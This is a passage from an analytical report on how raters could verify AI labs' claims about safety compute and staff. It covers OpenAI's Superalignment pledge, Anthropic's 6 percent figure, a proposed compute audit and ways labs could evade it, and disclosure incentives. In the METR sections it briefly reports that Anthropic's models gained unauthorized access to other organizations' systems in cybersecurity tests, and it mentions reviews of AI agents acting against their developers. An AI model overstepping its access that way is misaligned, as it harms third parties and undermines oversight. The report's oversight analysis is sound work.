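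| Anonymous insiders | 4 | 6 | Facts that nobody dares to state openly | Readers can't tell how the sources know, or whether they share one origin |
| Published research | 5 | 4 | That particular people did particular work | Papers appear late, and much work never becomes a paper |
| Staff pages and professional profiles | 7 | 5 | Names and job titles | Titles are vague, entries go out of date, and companies write their own pages |
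| Second-hand talk | 6 | 7 | Where to look next | Nobody can trace or question the original speaker |

Published research and profiles are much stronger evidence for staffing claims than for compute claims, because anyone can check a list of names one by one. A paper that lists the models trained for it gives a rough minimum for the compute used, but it leaves out failed or unpublished experiments. The Superalignment team's December 2023 paper showed that the team was running experiments, but it would have looked much the same whether the team had 2 percent or 20 percent of OpenAI's compute.

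Documents rank first because one page can show both a team's share of compute and the lab's total. The best document for checking OpenAI's pledge would have been its quarterly compute budget. Three or four of these budgets must have covered the team's ten months, and a reporter who saw them all could have calculated the team's regular allocation.

A single leaked budget might mislead, because the leaker could have picked the worst quarter. Ilya Sutskever described a similar selection in October 2025, in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's independent directors had talked with him about his concerns over Sam Altman's conduct, then asked him to collect "supporting screenshots", and he sent them a 52-page memo. The screenshots may all have been genuine, but a file compiled to support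 a view can't show how often events contradicted it.

### Two accounts of the same team's compute

On May 5, 2024, Dan H reported second-hand that OpenAI employees had complained that the Superalignment team had too much compute. Sixteen days later, Kahn reported that the team never received close to the promised amount.

Both could be true. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 500 researchers and 150 units of research compute in May 2024, on a scale where its July 2023 stock is 100. If 100 researchers used 110 units for the largest training runs, the other 400 shared the remaining 40. If the 25 people on Superalignment had 3 of those units and their 375 colleagues had 37, each team member had 0.12 units and each colleague about 0.10. The colleagues would have had some reason to complain, yet the team would have had 3 percent of the July 2023 stock instead of 20.

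The two accounts may also describe different months. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, and Dan H gave no dates for what he had heard. He also recalled team members talking about being ready to use their compute for automated safety research, which could refer to compute they expected to get later.

Dan H probably knew people inside the company. Nine days before Sutskever announced that he was leaving, Dan H wrote that Sutskever had pushed for the team's compute when he was still there. That fits Kahn's later report that Sutskever never went back to work after the attempt to remove Altman.

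A rater who accepted these complaints as corroboration would have raised OpenAI's credited share from 0 to 20 percent on May 5 and returned it to 0 on May 21. A rater who used probabilities would have changed the score less. Suppose the probability that employees would complain this way was 0.5 if OpenAI was keeping its pledge and 0.25 if it wasn't, since people can envy even a modest budget. A rater who had thought there was an even chance that OpenAI was keeping its pledge would then raise that estimate to two in three. If the score is 20 percent for a kept pledge and 2 percent otherwise, the probability-weighted score rises from 11 to 14 percent.

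The rater's mistake would have been giving credit for a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had secured, when Dan H's remarks supported only the claim that the team had a lot of compute by its colleagues' standards. Trusting Dan H would not have been the problem, since he may have repeated exactly what he heard. A claim should get credit only up to the amount its evidence supports, and these remarks didn't include an amount.

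### Six sources, one team

Kahn's half a dozen sources are stronger evidence than Dan H's remarks, but not six times as strong as one good source. If six people learned the team's share from the same budget meeting, their agreement makes it less likely that anyone misheard the figure, but a rater still has only one observation of the budget.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. The number of separate observations that *n* sources are worth is

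**n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

where *ρ* is the correlation between the sources' errors. It is 0 if they go wrong independently and 1 if they all go wrong together. With *ρ* at 0.5, six sources are worth 1.7 separate ones, and with *ρ* at 0.8 they are worth 1.2. Adding more people from the same group hardly helps. At 0.5, even sixty sources would be worth slightly less than two. Nobody can measure *ρ* for a group of anonymous insiders, but it is unlikely to be near zero for people describing one small team.

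A rater should count sources for each statement, not for the article as a whole. Everyone Kahn spoke to said that the team never got close to 20 percent, but only one source told him that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the promised amount.

One source disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, which makes the others' accounts a little more believable, because people who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on its dates. The sources could still have shared a bias. Most research teams want more chips, and people close to this one could compare its budget with a public promise. A better second source would be someone who saw the same events from a different position, such as an engineer who scheduled jobs on OpenAI's chips or a researcher whose team received the compute instead.

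Sutskever's deposition shows how a long file can depend on one person. He testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati. She was also his only source for the memo's claims about why Altman and Greg Brockman had left earlier jobs. He had not checked the claim about Altman with Brad Lightcap, whose account Murati was passing on, or the claim about Brockman with Brockman himself. On those points the directors had only one senior witness, though they might have thought they had two.

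Sutskever was asked about a disputed safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He said he had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but now realized he had not. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". A rater could treat remarks like Dan H's the same way, asking the company for the team's share and giving no points until it answers.

### Why silence did not confirm the pledge

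The lack of public complaints before mid-May 2024 was hard to interpret because exit agreements threatened departing employees' equity. According to Kahn, the terms also barred former employees from acknowledging that the non-disparagement clause existed, and people who refused to sign lost their equity too. Outsiders therefore couldn't allow for the pressure on former staff until Vox reported the agreements.

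The effect on a rater's estimate can be large. Suppose the chance of hearing no complaint in the first ten months was 0.95 if OpenAI was keeping its pledge, and 0.4 if it was breaking the pledge and staff could speak freely. If a rater started from an even chance, silence would raise the probability that OpenAI was keeping its pledge to 0.70. But if threats to people's equity raised the chance of silence under a broken pledge to 0.85, the probability would rise only to 0.53. The weighted score would be 14.7 percent in the first case and 11.5 percent in the second, so a rater who didn't know about the agreements would have scored OpenAI about three points too high.

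This kind of pressure also affects which rumors get out. An employee who complains that the safety team has too many chips risks little, but a member of that team who says the company is breaking a public promise risks a job and perhaps a lot of money. So Dan H was more likely to hear the first kind of remark, whichever was closer to the truth.

The new exit terms that Altman promised don't protect people who still work at OpenAI. A rater could ask every company for its current exit terms and for a written statement that past and present employees may discuss safety staffing and compute. Until a company provides both, the rater shouldn't count an absence of complaints in its favor.

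### What the Musk trial put on record

Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, went to a jury in spring 2026. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial, including parts of depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and Murati. The four knew, or could have found out, how OpenAI divided its compute. But the lawyers had little reason to ask them for the safety team's share. According to SecurityWeek, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

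One witness, Rosie Campbell, did testify about safety staffing. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left.

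Campbell's testimony counts against OpenAI's assurances earlier that year that safety work would continue across the company. She says that OpenAI broke up another safety team about five months after Jason Kwon's letter to the senators, and that at least one member could not continue her work elsewhere in the company.

Some insider evidence also supports OpenAI. For *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April. Kokotajlo was critical of OpenAI, but he said that some people from Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The two accounts are compatible, because a company may find room for alignment researchers but not for people who study how AI could concentrate power, which was a particular concern of Campbell's team.

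Campbell's testimony, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, included neither a headcount nor a share of compute. In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked her whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A rater would have learned from this testimony that a safety team closed, but not whether OpenAI was keeping the 20 percent pledge.

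Most readers also get sworn testimony second-hand. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment too, but OpenAI had confirmed in May of that year that it was dissolving the team. Campbell may have mixed up the dates, or the reporter may have conflated two events. A rater should cite the official transcript rather than a news story, because the transcript would show which happened.

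A federal jury sided with OpenAI over Elon Musk (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), but a company shouldn't get credit for safety resources just for winning a case about something else.

### Counting safety staff from outside

Outsiders can check headcounts more easily than compute, because people sign papers, describe their jobs online and announce when they leave. A rater can start with two lists, one of people who wrote the company's recent safety papers and one of people who list a job on its safety teams in their professional profiles. Each list will miss some people, but the overlap helps the rater estimate how many.

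Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If the first list has *a* names, the second has *b*, and *m* names are on both, the estimated size of the team is

**N ≈ (a × b) / m**

Suppose a rater finds 18 authors and 15 profiles, with 10 people on both lists. The profiles include 10 of the 18 authors, or 56 percent. If they include the same proportion of the whole team, the team has about 15/0.56, or 27 people. Allowing for chance alone, the likely range is about 23 to 32. The team has at least 23 people if everyone on the lists belongs to it, because the rater has already found 23 different names.

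The assumptions behind the formula could cause larger errors than chance does. People who publish may be more likely to keep detailed profiles, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Engineers who build product filters may do neither, so the method could miss them completely.

Author lists can also make a team look bigger than it is, because they include interns, university collaborators and colleagues who helped with a single experiment. If four of the 18 authors don't belong to the team and none of those four is on the profile list, the estimate falls from 27 to 21. Profiles can mislead too, since many AI companies call nearly all their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff" and some people don't update their entries for months after leaving. Neither list shows how much of a person's week goes to safety, so the result is a count of people, not full-time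 equivalents.

A change in the number of papers is even harder to interpret. Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, the number of authors on published papers could have fallen even if nobody had left.

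Departures provide another check, as at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and about 16 remained in August, so about 14 had left. Goldman named ten people who left, including Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo himself and William Saunders, another former colleague who appears in the article, bring the total to 12. The names account for 10 to 12 of the roughly 14 departures, or 71 to 86 percent.

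This is decent support for the estimate, because a rater can check each name against that person's own announcement or profile. But the count has several likely errors:

- Kokotajlo's figures were round. If "about 30" means 27 to 33 and "about 16" means 14 to 18, between 9 and 19 people left, which is anywhere from 33 to 58 percent of the group. The ten named departures rule out only the very bottom of that range.
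- Kokotajlo had left in April, so his figure for August must have depended partly on what others told him or announced.
- Sutskever was also chief scientist of the whole company. Counting him as one full-time safety researcher overstates the loss in working hours.
- Departures don't include new hires. If OpenAI had recruited eight AGI safety researchers in the same months, it would have had 24, not 16.

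The last error matters most to a rater who wants to know the size of the team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safe and capable systems, but the statement she published included no headcount. A rater could have recorded at least ten departures from AGI safety work in 2024, but not how many people were doing that work by the end of the summer.

Insiders may also be counting different groups. Leike said in July 2023 that Superalignment had about 20 people, and Kahn reported about 25 at its end. Kokotajlo's 30 covered everyone working on AGI safety, including people on other teams. A rater who put the three numbers in order would see steady growth, but part of the increase comes from the wider definition.

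### A minimum standard for corroboration

A rater could publish a standard along these lines before scoring anyone:

1. The evidence must concern the same resource, total and period as the claim, and be precise enough to tell the claimed figure from half of it.
2. At least one source must have first-hand knowledge, for example from seeing the budget, scheduling the chips or working on the team.
3. A second piece of evidence must reach the same fact by a separate route, such as a document, a person from another part of the company, or a list of names that the rater has checked. People from one team count as one route.
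4. Silence counts for nothing unless the rater has seen the company's exit terms and they leave people free to speak.
5. Credit goes only up to the amount that the evidence supports, and it expires after six months unless someone updates the figure.

Marking a claim as disputed should require less evidence than corroborating it. One first-hand source is enough, because the company can answer with its own records, while insiders who speak up may lose money or their jobs. A disputed claim would lose any provisional credit until the company provided evidence that met the full standard.

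Under these rules, Dan H's remarks would have earned OpenAI no credit, since they were second-hand and contained no amount. Leike's posts were first-hand but didn't give an amount either. Kahn's article is stronger evidence because his sources measured the team's compute against the right total, which is what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But his sources were all close to one team, so the article would have justified marking the pledge as disputed, not setting a new figure. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent fails the first test until someone establishes what it is a percentage of. For staff, Kokotajlo's estimate and ten departures that the rater had checked would have met the standard for a modest finding that OpenAI lost at least ten people from its AGI safety work in 2024.

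## Could compute figures be audited from inside the companies?

The best evidence for a compute claim is the company's own records. A rater can rely on them without a leak if the company lets an outsider read them. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20. An outsider with access to its records could check that figure.

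Anthropic published the figure alongside measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees AI agents' actions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also set out its methods so that other companies could take the same measurements. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. It was mainly interested in tracking, and perhaps slowing, the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes, its examples included reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents may use.

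### What the 6 percent measures

The denominator is R&D compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If R&D uses half of Anthropic's compute, roughly the share Epoch AI found for OpenAI in 2025, safety work used 3 percent of the total that week.

The definition of safety work could change the figure just as much, and the press coverage mostly left it out. EconoTimes gave the share, the denominator and the dates, but didn't say which jobs Anthropic counted as safety or how it sorted them.

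Anthropic relied heavily on its own model, Claude, to measure AI's role in research. IT之家 reported that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then assessed how much of each task AI had done, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the level of automation. A company could sort its compute jobs in a similar way, but an auditor would want to re-sort a sample by hand, because the company's own model would be producing the results used to judge the company.

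Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs little compute. It also described its figures as a snapshot and expected them to change if companies coordinated a slowdown.

For raters, the most useful part of the announcement was a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations. Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and would monitor metrics such as the ones it had just published. On October 15 it said it had begun giving such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. They also got company hardware and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

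No evaluator appears to have published a check of the 6 percent figure yet. METR released its first results from the new arrangement on November 5, but they concerned the speed of AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR may have seen compute records during this work, but a rater can't treat its access to the company as confirmation of every figure the company produces.

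### Scoring the 6 percent

The table shows scores for Anthropic's figure and OpenAI's 2023 pledge as of the day each company announced it. The weighted scores use the illustrative scale from the case for partial credit, with a 0.9 chance that a report of past compute use is true, a 0.3 chance for a promise without a schedule, and a baseline of 2 percent.

| Rule | Anthropic's figure, share of one week's R&D compute | OpenAI's pledge, share of compute secured by July 2023 |
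|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 6% | 20% |
| Partial credit, narrow reading | 6%, for that week only | 5% |
| Partial credit, weighted | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Corroboration | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's pledge ranks far ahead under full credit and still ranks first under the weighted score, but these rankings compare shares of different totals. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the 20 percent had shrunk to about 0.7 percent of its total by July 2026, even if OpenAI kept all of it reserved. Anthropic's 6 percent of R&D compute would be about 3 percent of its total if R&D takes half. A rater who accepted both companies' figures and converted them to shares of all compute in July 2026 would therefore put Anthropic ahead by a factor of about four.

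The corroboration rule does not distinguish between the two claims, although an auditor could have checked Anthropic's figure on the day it came out but could not have checked OpenAI's pledge.

Anthropic's 6 percent figure is also somewhat credible before anyone checks it, because a company inventing a flattering figure would probably have chosen a bigger one, given that OpenAI had advertised 20 percent. This is only modest evidence, since the true share could still be 3 percent. Half credit for six months would be reasonable. Anthropic would be credited with 3 percent until March 17, 2027, and would keep that credit only if an outsider had recomputed the share by then. This is a modest requirement, since six evaluators are already inside the company.

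### What one week can show about a year

Safety's share of a company's R&D compute can change from week to week without any change in policy. Suppose the share is 6 percent in one week, and the company spends 12 weeks of the year on large training runs, which lower the share. Assume total compute stays constant. If the 6 percent came from an ordinary week and safety gets 2 percent during training runs, the yearly average is 5.1 percent. If it came from a week with a large training run and safety gets 10 percent in ordinary weeks, the average is 9.1 percent.

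When compute use is growing, later weeks make up more of the year's total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at a factor of four per year. If its compute use grows at the same rate, the July week accounts for only about 1.9 percent of its 2026 total, while the last three months account for 39 percent. A safety share of 6 percent through September and 3 percent afterward would then average 4.8 percent over the year.

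Checking more weeks would give a more precise estimate. If the weekly share has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a single randomly chosen week gives the yearly average to within about 4 points either way, so a measured 6 percent is consistent with a yearly average anywhere from 2 to 10 percent. Twelve random weeks would narrow the margin to about 1.1 points either way.

But the week has to be random. If a company looked back over 52 such weeks, averaging 6 percent, and published the highest figure, it could expect to report about 10.5 percent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its week this way. An evaluator could remove the doubt by picking another week from the same year and asking for the same calculation.

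### The audit that Dean and Larsen propose

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen's proposal of November 2026 would replace the snapshot with a continuous record. They want companies to limit the compute they spend on making models more capable, and outsiders can only trust such a limit if they can see how a company divides its chips. The audit would work as follows:

1. **Log every job.** The company records the chip-hours, chip type and time period of each workload, along with who or what ran it. R&D jobs also carry their code and datasets, and pointers to any AI agents that started them or that they started.
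2. **Put the chips on one scale.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. **Classify the jobs.** AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capabilities work from everything else. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in service.
4. **Publish the totals.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company reports how it divided its compute, how it converted its chips, how large the error might be and which discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
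5. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the report.

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the recorded compute went where the company says it did and that the company has no unrecorded compute.

An auditor can look for compute missing from the log by comparing the log with what the company's chips could have done. A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available in a week. If its log, including idle time, adds up to 15.6 million, then 1.2 million are missing, or about 7 percent. That is more than the whole share Anthropic reported for safety work. A broken logging tool might explain the gap, but the auditor would have to find out. The comparison fails if the company rents chips the auditor doesn't know about, so the auditor would want cloud invoices as well as a tour of the data center. The 2020 proposal to measure the compute behind a single project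 relied on the same kind of comparison.

The random sample draws projects in proportion to their compute, so a company can't hide one huge mislabelled job among hundreds of small genuine ones. The table shows the chance that a reader will recognize at least one mislabelled project in 30 draws.

| Share of non-capabilities R&D compute that is mislabelled | Readers always recognize it | Readers recognize it half the time |
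|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 96% |

The sample from a single report would often miss small amounts of mislabelling. But with a report every two weeks, the auditor would draw 780 projects over a year, and if a company kept mislabelling even 2 percent of the compute, the auditor would almost certainly draw some of the mislabelled projects. Whether anyone recognized them would depend on how honestly the company described them.

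### How a company could still mislead the auditor

Larsen and Dean worry most about two kinds of evasion, and say that both can happen without deliberate deception. A company can classify capabilities work as something else, or have it done on compute outside its own records, for example by paying for another company's model to write and test its research code. They also acknowledge that executives may lie, and that staff may conspire without telling the executives.

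A company that wanted a better safety rating could inflate its share in several other ways:

- It could reserve chips for the safety team, leave them idle and count the idle hours as safety work.
- It could leave some R&D out of the denominator. If a company uses 6 of its 100 units of R&D compute for safety and omits 25 of the others, the share rises from 6 to 8 percent.
- It could count the tests it has to run on every new product.
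- It could put a safety researcher's name on a training run that the product team wanted anyway.

These tricks exploit loose accounting rules. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier identify a similar problem in laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute. Technical ambiguities in how to count cost and compute leave loopholes, so the paper proposes seven principles for accounting standards. One aim is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, which could happen if extra safety testing pushed a model over a legal threshold.

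Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. Anthropic's safety share could therefore be lower under their definition than under its own. Westover and Sheffield add that activities using little compute are negligible, so it hardly matters how a company classifies them. That principle suits a limit on capabilities but not a safety rating, because much good safety research uses little compute. An auditor who followed it could verify a company's capabilities compute quite well and still say little about its safety team.

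Larsen and Dean don't think their basic audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, but this estimate depends on those measures working as planned, and the scheme has not yet been implemented. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

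An error of 6 percent could barely affect a safety figure or make it useless, depending on what it is a percentage of. In the example disclosure, research without capabilities effects gets 4 percent of the company's compute. If the auditor could put 6 percent of all the compute in the wrong category, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. If the error were 6 percent of each category, the true share would be between 3.8 and 4.2 percent. A rater should ask the auditor for the error in the safety share itself.

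Companies would also have less reason to cheat on an audit for a safety rating than on one for a slowdown, since they would gain a few points rather than potentially months of progress on their main product. I suspect the basic version of the audit, with its logs and random samples, would be good enough for most ratings.

### How far companies have let outsiders in

Outside evaluators have already read confidential material at several companies, though mostly about the risks of AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so competing companies can evidently agree to the same outside assessment. Comparing their safety shares would require such an agreement.

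METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows what reviewers can find with this kind of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that, for a review earlier in 2026, Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no. An auditor of a compute log would look for similar mistakes, such as unlabelled jobs counted as safety work.

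Confidential evidence can also lower an evaluator's opinion of a company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

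Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. Under the new terms, according to 春夏冬, Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. But it can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster.

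Redactions would be less of a problem for a compute share. METR could write that it had recomputed the July figure from the logs and found it to be between 5 and 7 percent, without revealing what any job was for. Anthropic could hardly object that this would help a competitor, because it has already published the number. If Anthropic redacted the result anyway, METR's terms would let METR disclose the redaction, and a rater could infer that the recomputed figure probably didn't match the published one.

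METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing figure may worry that it won't be invited back. Anthropic's plan to admit several organizations would help, particularly if two of them calculated the share separately.

Even preparing for an outsider's visit can expose gaps in a company's records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about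 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A compute log could be incomplete even if the company compiled it honestly, as Anthropic apparently did its first count, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the company's own list of jobs is complete.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which a rater could use to describe how thorough such a check was. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Recomputing one week's share from records that Anthropic selected would be near the bottom of this scale. The strengthened version of Dean and Larsen's audit is meant to reach the top. A rater could publish the level beside the credited share, so that a 6 percent share checked once doesn't look as certain as one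 verified continuously.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It doesn't require them to report how many people work on safety or how much compute safety work gets. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic says its framework includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The company also has a separate voluntary safety policy that can go beyond the law's requirements.

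SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. An invented figure for safety compute might violate this rule, although a company could argue that a share of compute is not a statement about risk. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies include their compute reports in their SB 53 frameworks, which would make that argument harder to make. They suggest later moving the reports to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic may soon have that option, since it was planning in early November to sell shares to the public.

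New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar main duties. According to the trade publication The Paypers, large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires them to give figures on staff or compute.

Illinois goes further on verification with SB 315, adopted in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework will examine the share of compute it uses for safety only if the framework includes one. The auditor could measure a commitment to "at least 5 percent of our R&D compute, averaged over each quarter", but would have to decide what counted as "sufficient resources".

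## How each rule changes what companies choose to say

Whether a company words a claim precisely enough for an auditor to check depends partly on how raters will score it. A scoring rule therefore influences which claims companies make and how many of them are true. Economists worked out the basic incentives in the early 1980s, and organizations that rate charities and corporate climate reports have since seen them in practice.

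### Claims that cost nothing to make

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis of costless, uncheckable claims in 1982. In their model, a speaker who knows a fact sends a message to a listener, who then acts on it. The listener can't check the message but knows what the speaker wants and discounts the message accordingly. The speaker can convey less the further apart their interests are.

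Suppose a company uses between 0 and 20 percent of its compute for safety, with every value equally likely, and a rater wants to estimate that share correctly. The company wants the estimate to be 2 points too high. It can't credibly report an exact figure, because the rater would subtract 2 points and the company would respond by adding more. But it can credibly say whether its share is "low", meaning below 6 percent, or "high", meaning above it. A rater who hears "low" estimates 3 percent, the middle of the range from 0 to 6, and one who hears "high" estimates 13. A company at exactly 6 percent wants an estimate of 8, which is 5 points from either, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Companies below 6 percent do better by saying "low" and those above it by saying "high", so both tell the truth.

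If the company wants an estimate 5 or more points too high, no dividing line works and the rater learns nothing from the claim. This is true of any AI company that wants the highest possible score. The rater should then ignore the claim and keep its earlier estimate.

Real claims are rarely quite this empty, because leaks and disappointed employees can make a false claim costly.

### Claims that a company can prove

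Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed provable claims in 1981. Suppose five companies give safety 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of their compute, and each can prove its figure for free. If all of them stay silent, a rater who knows the five figures but not which company has which credits each with the average, 6 percent. The companies at 8 and 10 can do better by proving their figures. The average of the silent companies then falls to 4, so the company at 6 proves its figure too, and then so does the company at 4. Only the company at 2 has no reason to prove its figure, so the rater can infer it from the company's silence.

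This process can stop early if proof is costly. The table assumes every company starts out silent and gives the cost of proof in percentage points of credit. It also shows what happens if the rater gives silent companies zero credit, as the corroboration rule requires.

| Cost of proof | Companies that prove their share if silence earns the average of the silent group | Companies that prove their share if silence earns zero |
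|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 6, 8 and 10 | All five |
| 2.5 | 8 and 10 | 4, 6, 8 and 10 |
| 5 | None | 6, 8 and 10 |

Scoring silence as zero underestimates what a silent company does, since every company in the example does something. But it gives companies a stronger reason to produce proof than a more accurate score would. A rater who wants good estimates this year could reasonably treat silence differently from one who wants better evidence in three years.

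### When a false claim pays

A false claim is worth making when

**credit × gain > chance of exposure × penalty**

where *credit* is the fraction of the claim that the rater accepts and *gain* is what the company would get from full acceptance. Suppose the gain is 10, the chance of exposure is 20 percent and the penalty is 30. The expected penalty is then 6. A false claim pays under full credit (10 against 6) but not under half credit (5 against 6).

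The next table shows the company's net result for each choice, assuming that proof earns full credit under every rule and that saying nothing earns 0.

| Company's choice | Full credit | Half credit | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | +4 | −1 | −6 |
| True claim without proof | +10 | +5 | 0 |
| True claim with proof that costs 4 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| True claim with proof that costs 12 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

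Under full credit, an honest company never pays for proof, because its claim already earns all the credit it can get. Under half credit, it pays for proof that costs less than 5, and under the corroboration rule, it pays for proof that costs less than 10. If proof costs 12, an honest company still makes its claim without proof under half credit, but under the corroboration rule it would gain nothing by doing so, so it stays silent and the public doesn't learn a true figure.

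If half credit works, it becomes hard to justify. Suppose a rater chose it because about half of all claims were false. Once companies stop making false claims, the remaining claims deserve full credit, but any credit above 60 percent would give companies a reason to lie again. The rater must either keep discounting claims that are probably true or let the credit rise to about 60 percent, where roughly four claims in ten would be false.

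The formula also shows why companies might prefer vague claims, since a claim with no denominator or schedule is hard to expose. If the chance of exposure is 2 percent, the expected penalty is 0.6, and a company gains on average from a misleading claim even when the rater gives the claim only a tenth of full credit. A flat discount would therefore push companies from precise claims toward vague ones. A rater can prevent this by crediting a vague claim only for the minimum its wording promises, which may be nothing.

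### Charities and the program ratio

American charities have long had a similar reason to make their figures look better than they are. Donors and raters judge them partly by the program ratio, the share of spending that goes to a charity's mission rather than to administration or fundraising. Charities report the figures themselves on Form 990, a public annual filing with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Michelle Yetman, an accounting professor, told Byrne (2024) in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management* that the IRS doesn't audit these organizations because they owe no tax.

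A government report found that half of nonprofits claimed on their public forms to spend nothing on fundraising. *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) compared such claims with other records. Some charities' websites showed activities that must have cost money. For a sample of charities, audited financial statements often listed fundraising expenses that the same charity had left off its public form. The paper concluded that misreporting explained at least some of the reports of zero spending.

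Krishnan and colleagues then tested whether managers had a motive to misreport. Earlier research had linked reported expenses to managers' pay and to donations, so they used those links to measure how much each charity stood to gain from a better ratio. Misreporting was more likely where the gain was larger, as the exposure formula predicts. It was less likely at charities that used an outside accountant, and it became less likely after a 1998 accounting rule on how to divide the cost of activities that combine fundraising with charitable work. The drop after the rule suggests that clearer definitions help even without an audit.

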